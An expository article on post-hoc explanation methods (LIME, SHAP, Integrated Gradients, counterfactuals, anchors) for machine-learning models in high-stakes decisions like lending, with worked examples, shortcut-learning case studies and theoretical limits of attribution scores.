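# The limits of post-hoc explanations for self-learning algorithms in high-stakes decisions

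## What is a post-hoc explanation of a self-learning algorithm?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a computer model's output that a separate procedure produces afterwards. In the standard example, a bank refuses a loan because a program gave the application a low score, and the applicant asks why. If programmers wrote the program's rule by hand, somebody at the bank can look it up. But a self-learning algorithm gets its rule from data, and often nobody can read off the reason for the score. Post-hoc methods probe the finished program without changing it and summarise how its output depends on its input.

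Automated refusals are common enough that regulators deal with them. EBA (2025), the European Union's banking authority, lists the credit scoring of individuals among banks' uses of AI. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an interim report from Hamburg's data protection authority, a financial company automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, failed to give them adequate reasons when they asked, and paid a fine of 492,000 euros. The authority did not state whether the company's algorithm was self-learning. In another German case, which Moldova's data protection authority summarised in *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, the bank had written the algorithm's criteria itself. The algorithm rejected a customer with a good credit score and a high regular income, and the bank gave no specific justification.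 Such a bank can check its list of rules to find the one the customer failed, but a bank with a self-learning algorithm may have no such list.

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake does somebody serious harm that is hard to undo. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, mention loans, places on graduate programmes and invitations to job interviews. Courts also use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to release or detain, as Lipton noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). The mathematics can be the same as in a spam filter, but the person affected has more to lose.

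### How training produces a decision

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, describe training as a search for a function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into an output. The search needs examples. A lender's examples are past loans, each pairing what the bank knew about the borrower at the time with whether the borrower repaid. The developers pick a type of function, such as a linear function, a decision tree or a neural network. Each type has adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values determine the specific function. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match the known outcomes with as little error as possible. The finished function is the model. If the past borrowers are numerous and resemble future ones, the model should also predict well for people outside the training data.

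An invented applicant has an income of 32,000 euros, spends 45 per cent of it on debt payments, has two late payments on record and has been in the present job for fourteen months. The model turns these four inputs into a score of 0.61, an estimated 61 per cent chance that the applicant will repay. The bank then needs a threshold to turn the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.70 it would refuse this applicant, but with a threshold of 0.60 and the same model it would grant the loan. Spam filters work in the same way, discarding messages whose predicted chance of being spam exceeds some level, as a later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out. The bank can set the threshold outside the training, for instance by weighing the cost of a bad loan against that of a lost customer.

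This training procedure does not record reasons. It favours any pattern that lowers the error, whether or not the pattern makes sense. Lipton gives the example of a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image model trained on them might label every orange object a basketball and still do well on further photographs from the same collection.

One way to explain a model is to print it out in full. Renftle and colleagues consider this as an answer to the question of how a spam filter tells spam from other mail, and they find it correct but of little use to an ordinary user. One obstacle is the quantity of numbers. A small neural network with 50 inputs and two inner layers of 100 units each has 15,301 parameters, and large language models have billions. How any one parameter affects the output depends on the values of many others. The inputs can also be an obstacle.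 Developers often convert the raw data into quantities that help prediction but don't correspond to any word people use, such as a weighted blend of hundreds of measurements of an email's text. Even a short formula in terms of such blends would not help the user understand how the filter works.

This is a different problem from secrecy. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable when people cannot understand it even though they can inspect it. They call a model nonintuitive when people can understand its rules, but those rules rest on statistical relationships that defy intuition. For example, applicants could easily understand a model that lowered the score of everyone who applied after midnight, but they would still want to know why the time of application mattered.

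An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for people to see how it reaches its output. The American credit-scoring company FICO has trained credit models with logistic regression, citing interpretability as a motive. These models add up weighted inputs, such as the debt ratio and the number of late payments, and convert the sum into a probability. Lipton distinguishes three meanings of transparency in a model. In the strictest sense, a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. In a looser sense, each part of the model has a plain meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree covers all patients whose blood pressure exceeds a certain value. The third sense concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training arrives at a single solution, but Lipton found no such assurance for deep neural networks.

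### Explaining the finished model

A post-hoc method leaves the model unchanged. Some methods only query the model, submitting altered versions of the application and recording how the score changes. Others differentiate it, computing how steeply the score rises or falls as each input changes slightly. Querying requires no access to the model's internals, so it works on any type of model.

Most of the well-known methods are local, meaning that they explain one output for one case, here the 0.61 for this applicant. Günther and colleagues define a local post-hoc explanation algorithm as a procedure that receives a model and one case and returns an explanation, whose form depends on the method. A global explanation describes the whole model. One way to produce one is to train a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to reproduce the complex model's outputs for a large number of inputs.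 Renftle and colleagues use the common term "surrogate model" for this simple model. It predicts the complex model's output, which may differ from what borrowers actually do.

Feature attribution, a popular kind of local explanation, gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. Suppose the average applicant scores 0.78 and the refused applicant scores 0.17 less. An attribution might assign −0.10 to the debts, −0.07 to the late payments, −0.02 to the short time in the job and +0.02 to the income. SHAP and LIME, the two best-known attribution methods, both produce lists of numbers like this but calculate them differently. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a similar case that would have received a different decision, such as the same applicant with debt payments at 38 per cent of income and a score of 0.71. An anchor is a rule for which most matching cases receive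 the same decision. For example, nearly all applicants with debt payments above 40 per cent of income and at least one late payment might be refused.

Post-hoc explanations appeal partly because they let a lender keep its most accurate model and explain it later. Lipton adds that people may be interpretable only in this after-the-fact sense, because the process they use to make a decision may differ from the one they use to explain it.

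A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, so it can fail to match the model. How closely it matches is called its faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text to explain its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. The highlights would help users perform better, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct outputs, even though they have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation will mistake the explanation for the model's real grounds.

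They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information and will deviate from the model on some inputs. The practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given use, perhaps only for some kinds of case. The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility remains in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose AI models, organises its discussion of how to evaluate explanations around these two terms.

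### Four meanings of "why?"

Researchers often call all of this "interpretability". Lipton complained in 2016 that papers claimed this property for their models without defining it, and that it was "not a monolithic concept". Some researchers wanted grounds for trust, which could mean confidence in a model's accuracy or merely a feeling of ease with it. Others wanted to find hints of cause and effect in the data, to know whether a model would cope with conditions unlike those of its training, to give a human decision-maker more information than a score, or to check for discrimination. Lipton attributes these aims to a gap between what training optimises and what people care about. A test of accuracy would be enough if people wanted only low prediction error, but an employer also needs its hiring to be ethical and lawful, and nobody has a good way of writing those requirements as a quantity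 to optimise. The later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* concludes that researchers who offer a post-hoc explanation should set a clear objective for it and produce evidence that it meets that objective.

The applicant's question divides in a similar way. People who ask why something happened usually have a contrast in mind, according to the research in philosophy and the social sciences that *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reviews. Here it is presumably why the bank refused when it could have approved. But an answer can still take several forms. Renftle and colleagues list seven questions that a curious user might ask on finding a single email in the spam folder, among them how the filter separates spam from other mail and why its classification differs from the user's own opinion. For decisions about people, four questions cover most of what they want from an explanation:

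- How does the model behave on cases like this one?
- How did it come to behave that way?
- Is the decision right?
- What can the person do about it?

Full explainability means answering all four questions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly lists factual, normative, actionable and institutional explanations. An institutional explanation identifies who approved a judgment and who supervises it. The paper argues that having one kind of explanation does not automatically provide the others.

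Post-hoc methods most directly address the question about the model's behaviour. For the refused applicant, the answer might be that among people with similar incomes, the score drops sharply once debt payments pass 40 per cent of income. An analyst can establish this by querying the model, without knowing where the model came from or whether people with such debts actually default more often.

How the model came to behave that way depends on which past loans the bank collected, what it counted as repayment, and which type of function the developers chose. Lipton cites Caruana and colleagues' example of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Inspecting the model can reveal that pattern, but the cause lay outside the model. Fewer patients with asthma died because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital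 that used the model to decide whom to treat first might withdraw the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) distinguishes an "attribute" explanation, which covers only the inputs, from a "model" explanation, which also covers how the model arose from training data and background knowledge. Selbst and Barocas likewise hold that explaining why a model's rules are what they are requires examining how the model was developed.

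Whether a decision is right depends on standards and facts outside the model. A lender may have the wrong income on file, or may reject someone who would have repaid. A prediction can also be sound but rest on unacceptable grounds, as when a hiring decision is based directly or indirectly on race. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) covers part of this under justification, meaning whether the model should be used at all. That depends on its track record across the whole population and on whether its use is fair and legitimate. One of the paper's examples is using health costs to measure health needs. A model could predict costs very accurately and still misjudge who needs care. Even a model whose use is justified overall can be wrong about an individual applicant.

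Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims at a different decision in future, from contestation, which aims to undo a past one and which European data protection law provides for. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview can look for an internship. If the applicant would have had to be three years younger, there is no recourse, though there may be good grounds for a complaint. Someone who seeks recourse treats the model's decision as unproblematic and tries to meet its requirements, while someone who contests it suspects an error, which the institution may want to keep hidden for reasons such as liability.

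## How do attribution methods work, and what do they reveal?

Feature attribution works by comparison. Missed payments lower an applicant's score relative to some alternative, such as one fewer missed payment, the average applicant's record, or a clean record. LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods differ mainly in what they compare the case with and how they combine the comparisons. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that all of them involve such choices and that anyone who reports an attribution should report the choices too.

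Suppose a bank uses a very simple model:

score = 0.3 × income − 0.5 × missed payments

Income is in units of 10,000 euros, and the bank refuses everyone who scores below zero. One applicant with an income of 3 and two missed payments scores 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 and is refused. Across all applicants, the average income is 4 and the average number of missed payments is 1, so the average score is 0.7. This model is simple enough to understand without a post-hoc method, so it is useful for checking what each method returns.

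### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It rests on the idea that a complicated function may be nearly straight over a short distance. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the case in terms that a person understands. For a text these are the words it contains, and for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels. The model itself may work with quite different quantities.
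2. Make thousands of variants of the case by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
3. Run the model on every variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using only a handful of words or patches. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The weight of a variant z of the case x is

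π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a measure of distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. If f is the original model and g the linear one, the fit minimises the sum over all variants of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]². To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select up to K inputs with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those that remain.

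Tables of numbers have no words to delete, so *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) instead adds small random amounts to each input. Because the bank's model is linear everywhere, this version of LIME gives 0.3 for income and −0.5 for missed payments, or values slightly closer to zero if the fit penalises large coefficients. Each number is a rate, the change in the score from one more unit of income or one more missed payment, and would be the same for every applicant.

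When the model is less tidy, the width σ can change the explanation. Suppose a score is flat except for a sudden drop where debt payments reach 40 per cent of income, and the applicant is at 45 per cent. A narrow neighbourhood contains only cases above 40 per cent, so LIME gives debt a coefficient of about zero. A wide one contains cases on both sides of the drop, so debt gets a large negative coefficient. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the model is highly non-linear near the case, and suggested showing users how well the line fits. The method can also fail because of the terms chosen in step 1. For example, no selection of image patches can show that a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned.

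Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which words each prediction relied on. They trained small decision trees and logistic regressions to classify product reviews, limiting each model to ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on game theory. It uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payout is the difference between an applicant's score and the average score.

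The calculation starts from a value function, v(S), which is the output to expect if only the inputs in the set S are known. Most models can't run with blanks, so something has to stand in for the unknown inputs. A common solution is to borrow their values from other applicants picked at random, run the model for each and average the results. For the refused applicant this gives:

- v(nothing known) = 0.7, the average score
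- v(income known) = 0.3 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.4
- v(missed payments known) = 0.3 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.2
- v(both known) = −0.1, the actual score

SHAP then reveals the inputs one at a time and credits each with the change it causes in the expected score. If income comes first, the score falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and then to −0.1, so income gets −0.3 and missed payments get −0.5. If missed payments come first, the score falls from 0.7 to 0.2 and then to −0.1, and the credits are the same. The two attributions sum to −0.8, the total change from 0.7 to −0.1.

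In many models the order does matter. Imagine a rule that gives a point only to applicants who have both a job and a guarantor, and compare someone who has both with someone who has neither. Whichever input comes second gets the whole point. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each gets half. With M inputs, the attribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

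The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the weight given to each set, which is the share of all input orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With four inputs, for example, a set of one input gets a weight of 1! × 2! / 4!, or one twelfth. The second bracket is the change in expected output when i is added to the known inputs in S.

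Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a given value function, SHAP values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions account for the whole output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input whose contribution grows from one model to another never gets a smaller attribution. But filling in the unknown inputs differently changes the value function, and so produces different SHAP values that also have all three properties.

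The formula takes a lot of computation when a model has many inputs. Four inputs have 16 subsets, but 30 have more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does. They proved that with a particular set of weights the regression returns Shapley values. Subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full get the most weight, so with four inputs, a subset of one or three inputs counts twice as much as a subset of two. Faster versions exist for particular types of model, such as TreeSHAP for collections of decision trees.

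The neat result for the bank's model is an instance of a general theorem. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, studied additive models, which compute a separate term for each input and add the terms up:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

The terms can be curves of any shape. If SHAP fills in unknown values from randomly chosen applicants, the attribution of input i is its term minus the average of that term over all applicants, fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)]. Revealing an input replaces the average of its term with the actual value and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the change is the same in every order. This holds even when the inputs are strongly correlated. Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model on American census data and explained it with the standard Kernel SHAP software. The attributions for the input they plotted lay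 almost exactly on the model's own curve.

Logistic regression, which lenders use, is additive in the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default. SHAP therefore recovers each input's contribution if the analyst explains the log-odds rather than the probability. When inputs interact, SHAP splits the joint effect equally among them and reports only each input's total. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for richer models, including typical neural networks, SHAP values can be no better than guessing for inferring how the output responds to an input.

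### Two ways to fill in a missing input

Marginal SHAP takes the unknown values from any applicant, while conditional SHAP takes them only from applicants who match the case on the known inputs. To compute v(income known), marginal SHAP combines an income of 3 with the missed payments of all applicants, which average 1. Conditional SHAP uses only the missed payments of applicants whose income is 3, who may have missed more. Researchers also call the two versions "interventional" and "observational", respectively. They agree when the inputs are independent.

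*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a formula for conditional SHAP with two correlated inputs. If income and missed payments each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is −0.5, and the average of each changes linearly with the other, the formula gives the refused applicant −0.35 for income and −0.45 for missed payments. The total is still −0.8, but some of the blame has moved to income, because a below-average income already leads one to expect extra missed payments.

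If the bank drops income from its model and scores people by −0.5 × missed payments alone, marginal SHAP gives income zero, but conditional SHAP gives it −0.125, a quarter of the −0.5 gap, even though the model doesn't use income.

Marginal SHAP has a different weakness, which is that it may create artificial applicants who could not exist. In Rozenfeld's example, a model's inputs include age and whether someone has a driving licence, so the procedure can create licensed drivers under 16. The training data contained no such people, so the model's output for them is arbitrary, but it is still included in the average. This can distort the attributions in a model with interactions, though it does no harm in an additive model.

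Researchers have disagreed about which version to use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose, and gave an example for each version. For the marginal version, they trained a logistic regression to predict default using records from LendingClub, a site for loans between individuals. They ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value and set them to their averages one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's marginal attribution is exactly the change in output from setting that input to its average. Still, the test shows that applicants who followed the conditional ranking would reduce their predicted odds of default more slowly, because that ranking attributes importance to inputs that have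 little effect in the model.

The example on the other side came from biology. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and discard the rest. The conditional version recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave some credit to genes the model had discarded. A biologist looking for genes to test in the laboratory doesn't much care which of several equivalent genes a particular model kept.

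Rozenfeld rejects this compromise. He argues that conditional SHAP treats correlated inputs as if each caused the other, and that nobody should use it on such inputs. He considers the marginal version's impossible cases a practical problem that better data or better-behaved models could reduce. The marginal version does seem better for a refused applicant who wants to know how the bank's model behaves, since attributing the refusal to an input the model doesn't have would be misleading. An auditor may prefer the conditional version, because a bank's model might depend on a protected characteristic through its correlates. In a mortality model that Chen and colleagues built without body mass index, conditional SHAP still gave credit to body mass index because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs. Chen and colleagues note, though, that there are simpler ways to find such stand-ins.

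Users often don't choose between the conditional and marginal versions themselves. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then used the marginal one as an approximation. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used SHAP software default to the marginal version.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

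Someone with access to a neural network's internals can compute its gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input, for a given case. This takes little computation, because training uses the same kind of calculation. For images, researchers usually display the result as a saliency map, where the pixels with the largest gradients are brightest.

A gradient can be zero even when the input matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so attribution based on the gradient assigns the input no importance, even though the output would drop from 1 to 0 if the input were 0.

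Their solution, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. As with SHAP, the attributions sum to the difference between the outputs for the case and the baseline. In practice, a program computes the slopes at a series of points and adds them up. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 per cent. They advised developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the difference in outputs and add points if they don't match.

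Integrated Gradients divides credit differently from SHAP when inputs interact. Take a function equal to the smaller of two inputs, a baseline of 0 for both, and a case with values 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the case. The Shapley calculation gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective", but argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the claims of uniqueness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied four new sets of conditions that single it out among a class of methods.

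The user has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that carries no signal and scores close to zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. This has a side effect that follows directly from the formula: a pixel that is black in the photograph as well always gets zero. For a loan there is no obvious equivalent of a black image. One could compare the applicant with the average applicant, or with someone who has no income and no missed payments. On the bank's model, the methods give these results:

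| Method | Comparison | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | slightly different applicants | 0.3 per unit | −0.5 per payment |
| Marginal SHAP, Integrated Gradients | average applicant | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Conditional SHAP, correlation −0.5 | average applicant | −0.35 | −0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | no income, no missed payments | +0.9 | −1.0 |

Every row is a correct calculation for the same model and applicant. Income counts against the applicant in the second row because 3 is below the average of 4, and in the applicant's favour in the last row because 3 is more than zero. A bank that told the applicant only "income: −0.3" would leave out what the income was compared with.

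### Counterfactuals and anchors

Günther and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation, in its strict form, as the closest case that gets a different decision. For a case x, the method looks for the smallest change v such that x + v gets a different decision. Real software searches by trial and error, so it may return a case that gets a different decision but isn't the closest.

For the bank's applicant, the closest case has about 880 euros more income and 0.15 fewer missed payments. Nobody can miss 0.15 fewer payments, so a usable method must also restrict the search to changes that are possible. If the number of missed payments has to stay at two, the counterfactual is an income of about 33,400 euros. Which case is closest also depends on the units. If the bank measured income in single euros, even a small change in income would count as a large distance, and the closest case would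 differ almost entirely in missed payments.

An anchor is a rule whose quality is measured by its precision and coverage. Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision, and coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it. The bank's model refuses everyone with at least two missed payments and an income of 30,000 euros or less, so this rule has a precision of 100 per cent. If 8 of every 100 applicants satisfy it, its coverage is 8 per cent. The simpler rule "at least two missed payments" might cover 20 of every 100 applicants, but some of them earn enough to get the loan. If the model refuses 13 of the 20, precision falls to 65 per cent. The user has to decide how many exceptions to accept in exchange for a rule that applies to more people.

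### Finding shortcuts

The best evidence that these methods are useful comes from developers and auditors who used them to find faults. Many of the faults were shortcuts, patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere, like the orange colour in Lipton's basketball example.

In the most famous example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a deliberately flawed model to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They picked 20 training images so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the model learned to label snowy pictures "wolf". They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the patches LIME highlighted, only 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned the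 snow. The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without the explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from being asked again.

The same paper describes another case, in which nobody planted the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to sort messages from old internet newsgroups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that it was using words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the model's accuracy was 57.3 per cent, little better than chance. People recruited online, who had no expertise in machine learning, then read LIME's explanations and removed the words that seemed irrelevant.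 Three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, produced models that did much better on the websites.

Attribution can also reveal mistakes in a model's design. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, and noticed that several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. This happened because a flaw in the architecture kept the network from combining information about atoms with information about their bonds.

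Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models using similar data. The 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, and the 408 images with it came largely from figures in scientific publications, so any consistent difference between the two sources would predict the diagnosis. When tested on X-rays from Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance.

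Saliency maps helped explain why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the edges of the image, drawn arrows, and the small letters that radiographers use to mark left and right. The style of these letters differed between the two sources. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the letters affected the predictions by swapping them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of disease moved accordingly, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds.

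The swapping experiment makes this case convincing. The researchers used the saliency maps to decide where to look, then changed the image and showed that the letters affected the output. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, a later study, found saliency maps that highlighted the lower lungs but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. From the maps alone, it could describe these only as possible shortcuts. Testing in another hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a shortcut can work in both places, for example if a model can detect a patient's sex from the X-ray and more men than women have the disease in both hospitals.

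Researchers have since moved from examining single pictures to searching more systematically. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. The paper used attribution methods to show that shortcuts are widespread in models trained without labelled examples. Developers build many other systems on such models, so a shortcut in one can spread to them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites its research group's earlier finding that models for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans exploited signs of patients' sex and race that people could not see.

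*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), from the same line of work, compares three models. The first is the model being audited. The second predicts the characteristic that the auditor is worried about, such as sex. The third does the same task as the audited model but was trained on data roughly balanced for that characteristic. For each image, the method divides each model's attribution map into a grid and ranks the squares by importance. It then measures how closely the audited model's ranking agrees with the second model's, after removing whatever the third model's ranking can account for. Strong remaining agreement suggests a shortcut. The method also groups images with similar patterns, because a shortcut may affect only some images and not show up in an average over the whole dataset.

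Achara and colleagues applied this to chest X-rays, skin images, tissue slides and two sets of ordinary photographs. The groups differed in their error rates, and an auditor could use them to pick out a subset of images containing a large share of the model's mistakes. Like DeGrave and colleagues, they then intervened in the models. Suppressing the suspected shortcut regions while strengthening the task-relevant ones generally narrowed the performance gaps between groups. But the auditor has to name the suspect characteristic in advance and have data that record it, so the method won't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

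## What can be concluded from an attribution score?

Even for a model with only two inputs, it can be wrong to conclude that an input with a large attribution score mattered to the decision and one with a score of zero did not. A developer who suspects that an image model relies on a shortcut can alter the image and see whether the output changes, but a refused applicant usually gets only a list of scores.

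### A tree with two inputs

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a small decision tree whose two inputs are each "yes" or "no":

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 3/2 |
| no | no | −1/2 |

The case to explain is the first row. Input 1 alone determines its output, because the output is 1 whenever input 1 is "yes", whatever input 2 is.

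For the SHAP calculation, suppose all four combinations are equally common. The inputs are then independent, so the marginal and conditional versions agree. The value function is:

- v(nothing known) = (1 + 1 + 3/2 − 1/2) / 4 = 0.75
- v(input 1 known) = (1 + 1) / 2 = 1
- v(input 2 known) = (1 + 3/2) / 2 = 1.25
- v(both known) = 1

If input 1 comes first, the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1, so input 1 gets 0.25 and input 2 gets 0. If input 2 comes first, the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1.25 and then falls to 1, so input 2 gets 0.5 and input 1 gets −0.25. The averages are 0 for input 1 and 0.25 for input 2. SHAP therefore assigns zero to the input that fixes the output, and all the credit to an input that could change without affecting the output.

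The misleading score can be arbitrarily large. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, studied the same tree with 3/2 and −1/2 replaced by 1 + 2α and 1 − 6α, which equal the original values when α = 1/4. For any α, input 1 gets a score of 0 and input 2 gets a score of α. With α = 100, the two lower rows of the table become 201 and −599, and input 2's score becomes 100. The output for the case is still 1 and doesn't depend on input 2. They also proved that for any number of inputs from four upwards, there are models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs in which an input that plays no part in determining the output gets the largest score.

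The numbers above are exact, so more computing power would not help. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) stresses that SHAP software approximates values that can themselves mislead. The paper attributes this to the value function rather than Shapley's formula, and proposes a logic-based replacement.

### Which question does SHAP answer?

One can reply that SHAP worked as intended, because the scores of 0 and 0.25 add up to the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.75.

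Comparing the case with each of the four combinations and averaging the results gives the same SHAP values. The output is 1.5 higher than for (no, no), and the Shapley calculation gives 0.5 of this to input 1 and 1 to input 2. The output is 0.5 lower than for (no, yes), and this −0.5 goes entirely to input 1. The other two combinations have the same output as the case, so both inputs get zero. Input 1 averages (0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0, and input 2 averages 1/4. Input 1 therefore scores zero because its "yes" raises its score in one comparison and lowers it by the same amount in another.

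So SHAP gives a defensible answer to the question of why this case scored above average, but a wrong answer to the question of which input the output depends on. The second reading already appeared in earlier work on Shapley explanations, which, as Létoffé and colleagues point out, took a score of zero to mean that an input contributed nothing.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, try to sort out such disputes by asking what it would mean for an input to be irrelevant. They distinguish several meanings:

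- **Functional:** changing the input doesn't change the model's output, either anywhere or just near one case.
- **Statistical:** the input carries no information about the outcome, either alone or once the other inputs are known.
- **Risk-based:** leaving the input out doesn't make the best achievable predictions any worse.
- **Causal:** intervening on the input in the real world doesn't change the outcome.

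An input can be irrelevant in one sense and relevant in another. Suppose a bank records income twice and its model uses the average of the two entries. Once one entry is known, the other is statistically irrelevant, but the model's output depends on both. In the two-input tree, input 2 is functionally irrelevant for the case (yes, yes), but it matters a lot when input 1 is "no".

In SHAP, the choice of value function determines which question the scores address. Raskutti and colleagues compare four:

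| Value of a set of inputs | Question behind the scores |
|---|---|
| Output when all other inputs come from one reference case | What makes this output differ from the reference case's? |
| Average output among cases that share these inputs' values | How does learning these values change the output to expect? |
| Average output after an intervention sets these inputs | How would setting these inputs change the output? |
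| Prediction error of a model that uses only these inputs | How much do these inputs help to predict the outcome? |

Marginal SHAP averages the answers to the first question over many reference cases, and conditional SHAP answers the second. Neither shows how the score would change if one detail of the application changed, which is probably what an applicant wants to know.

A score of zero doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant, whichever value function one chooses. An input that adds nothing to any set of other inputs always gets zero, but so does an input whose positive and negative contributions cancel out. Integrated Gradients has the same problem, because slopes of opposite sign along the path can cancel. Raskutti and colleagues caution that they are describing a logical gap and that, for the causal version, they know of no research showing that cancellation is common.

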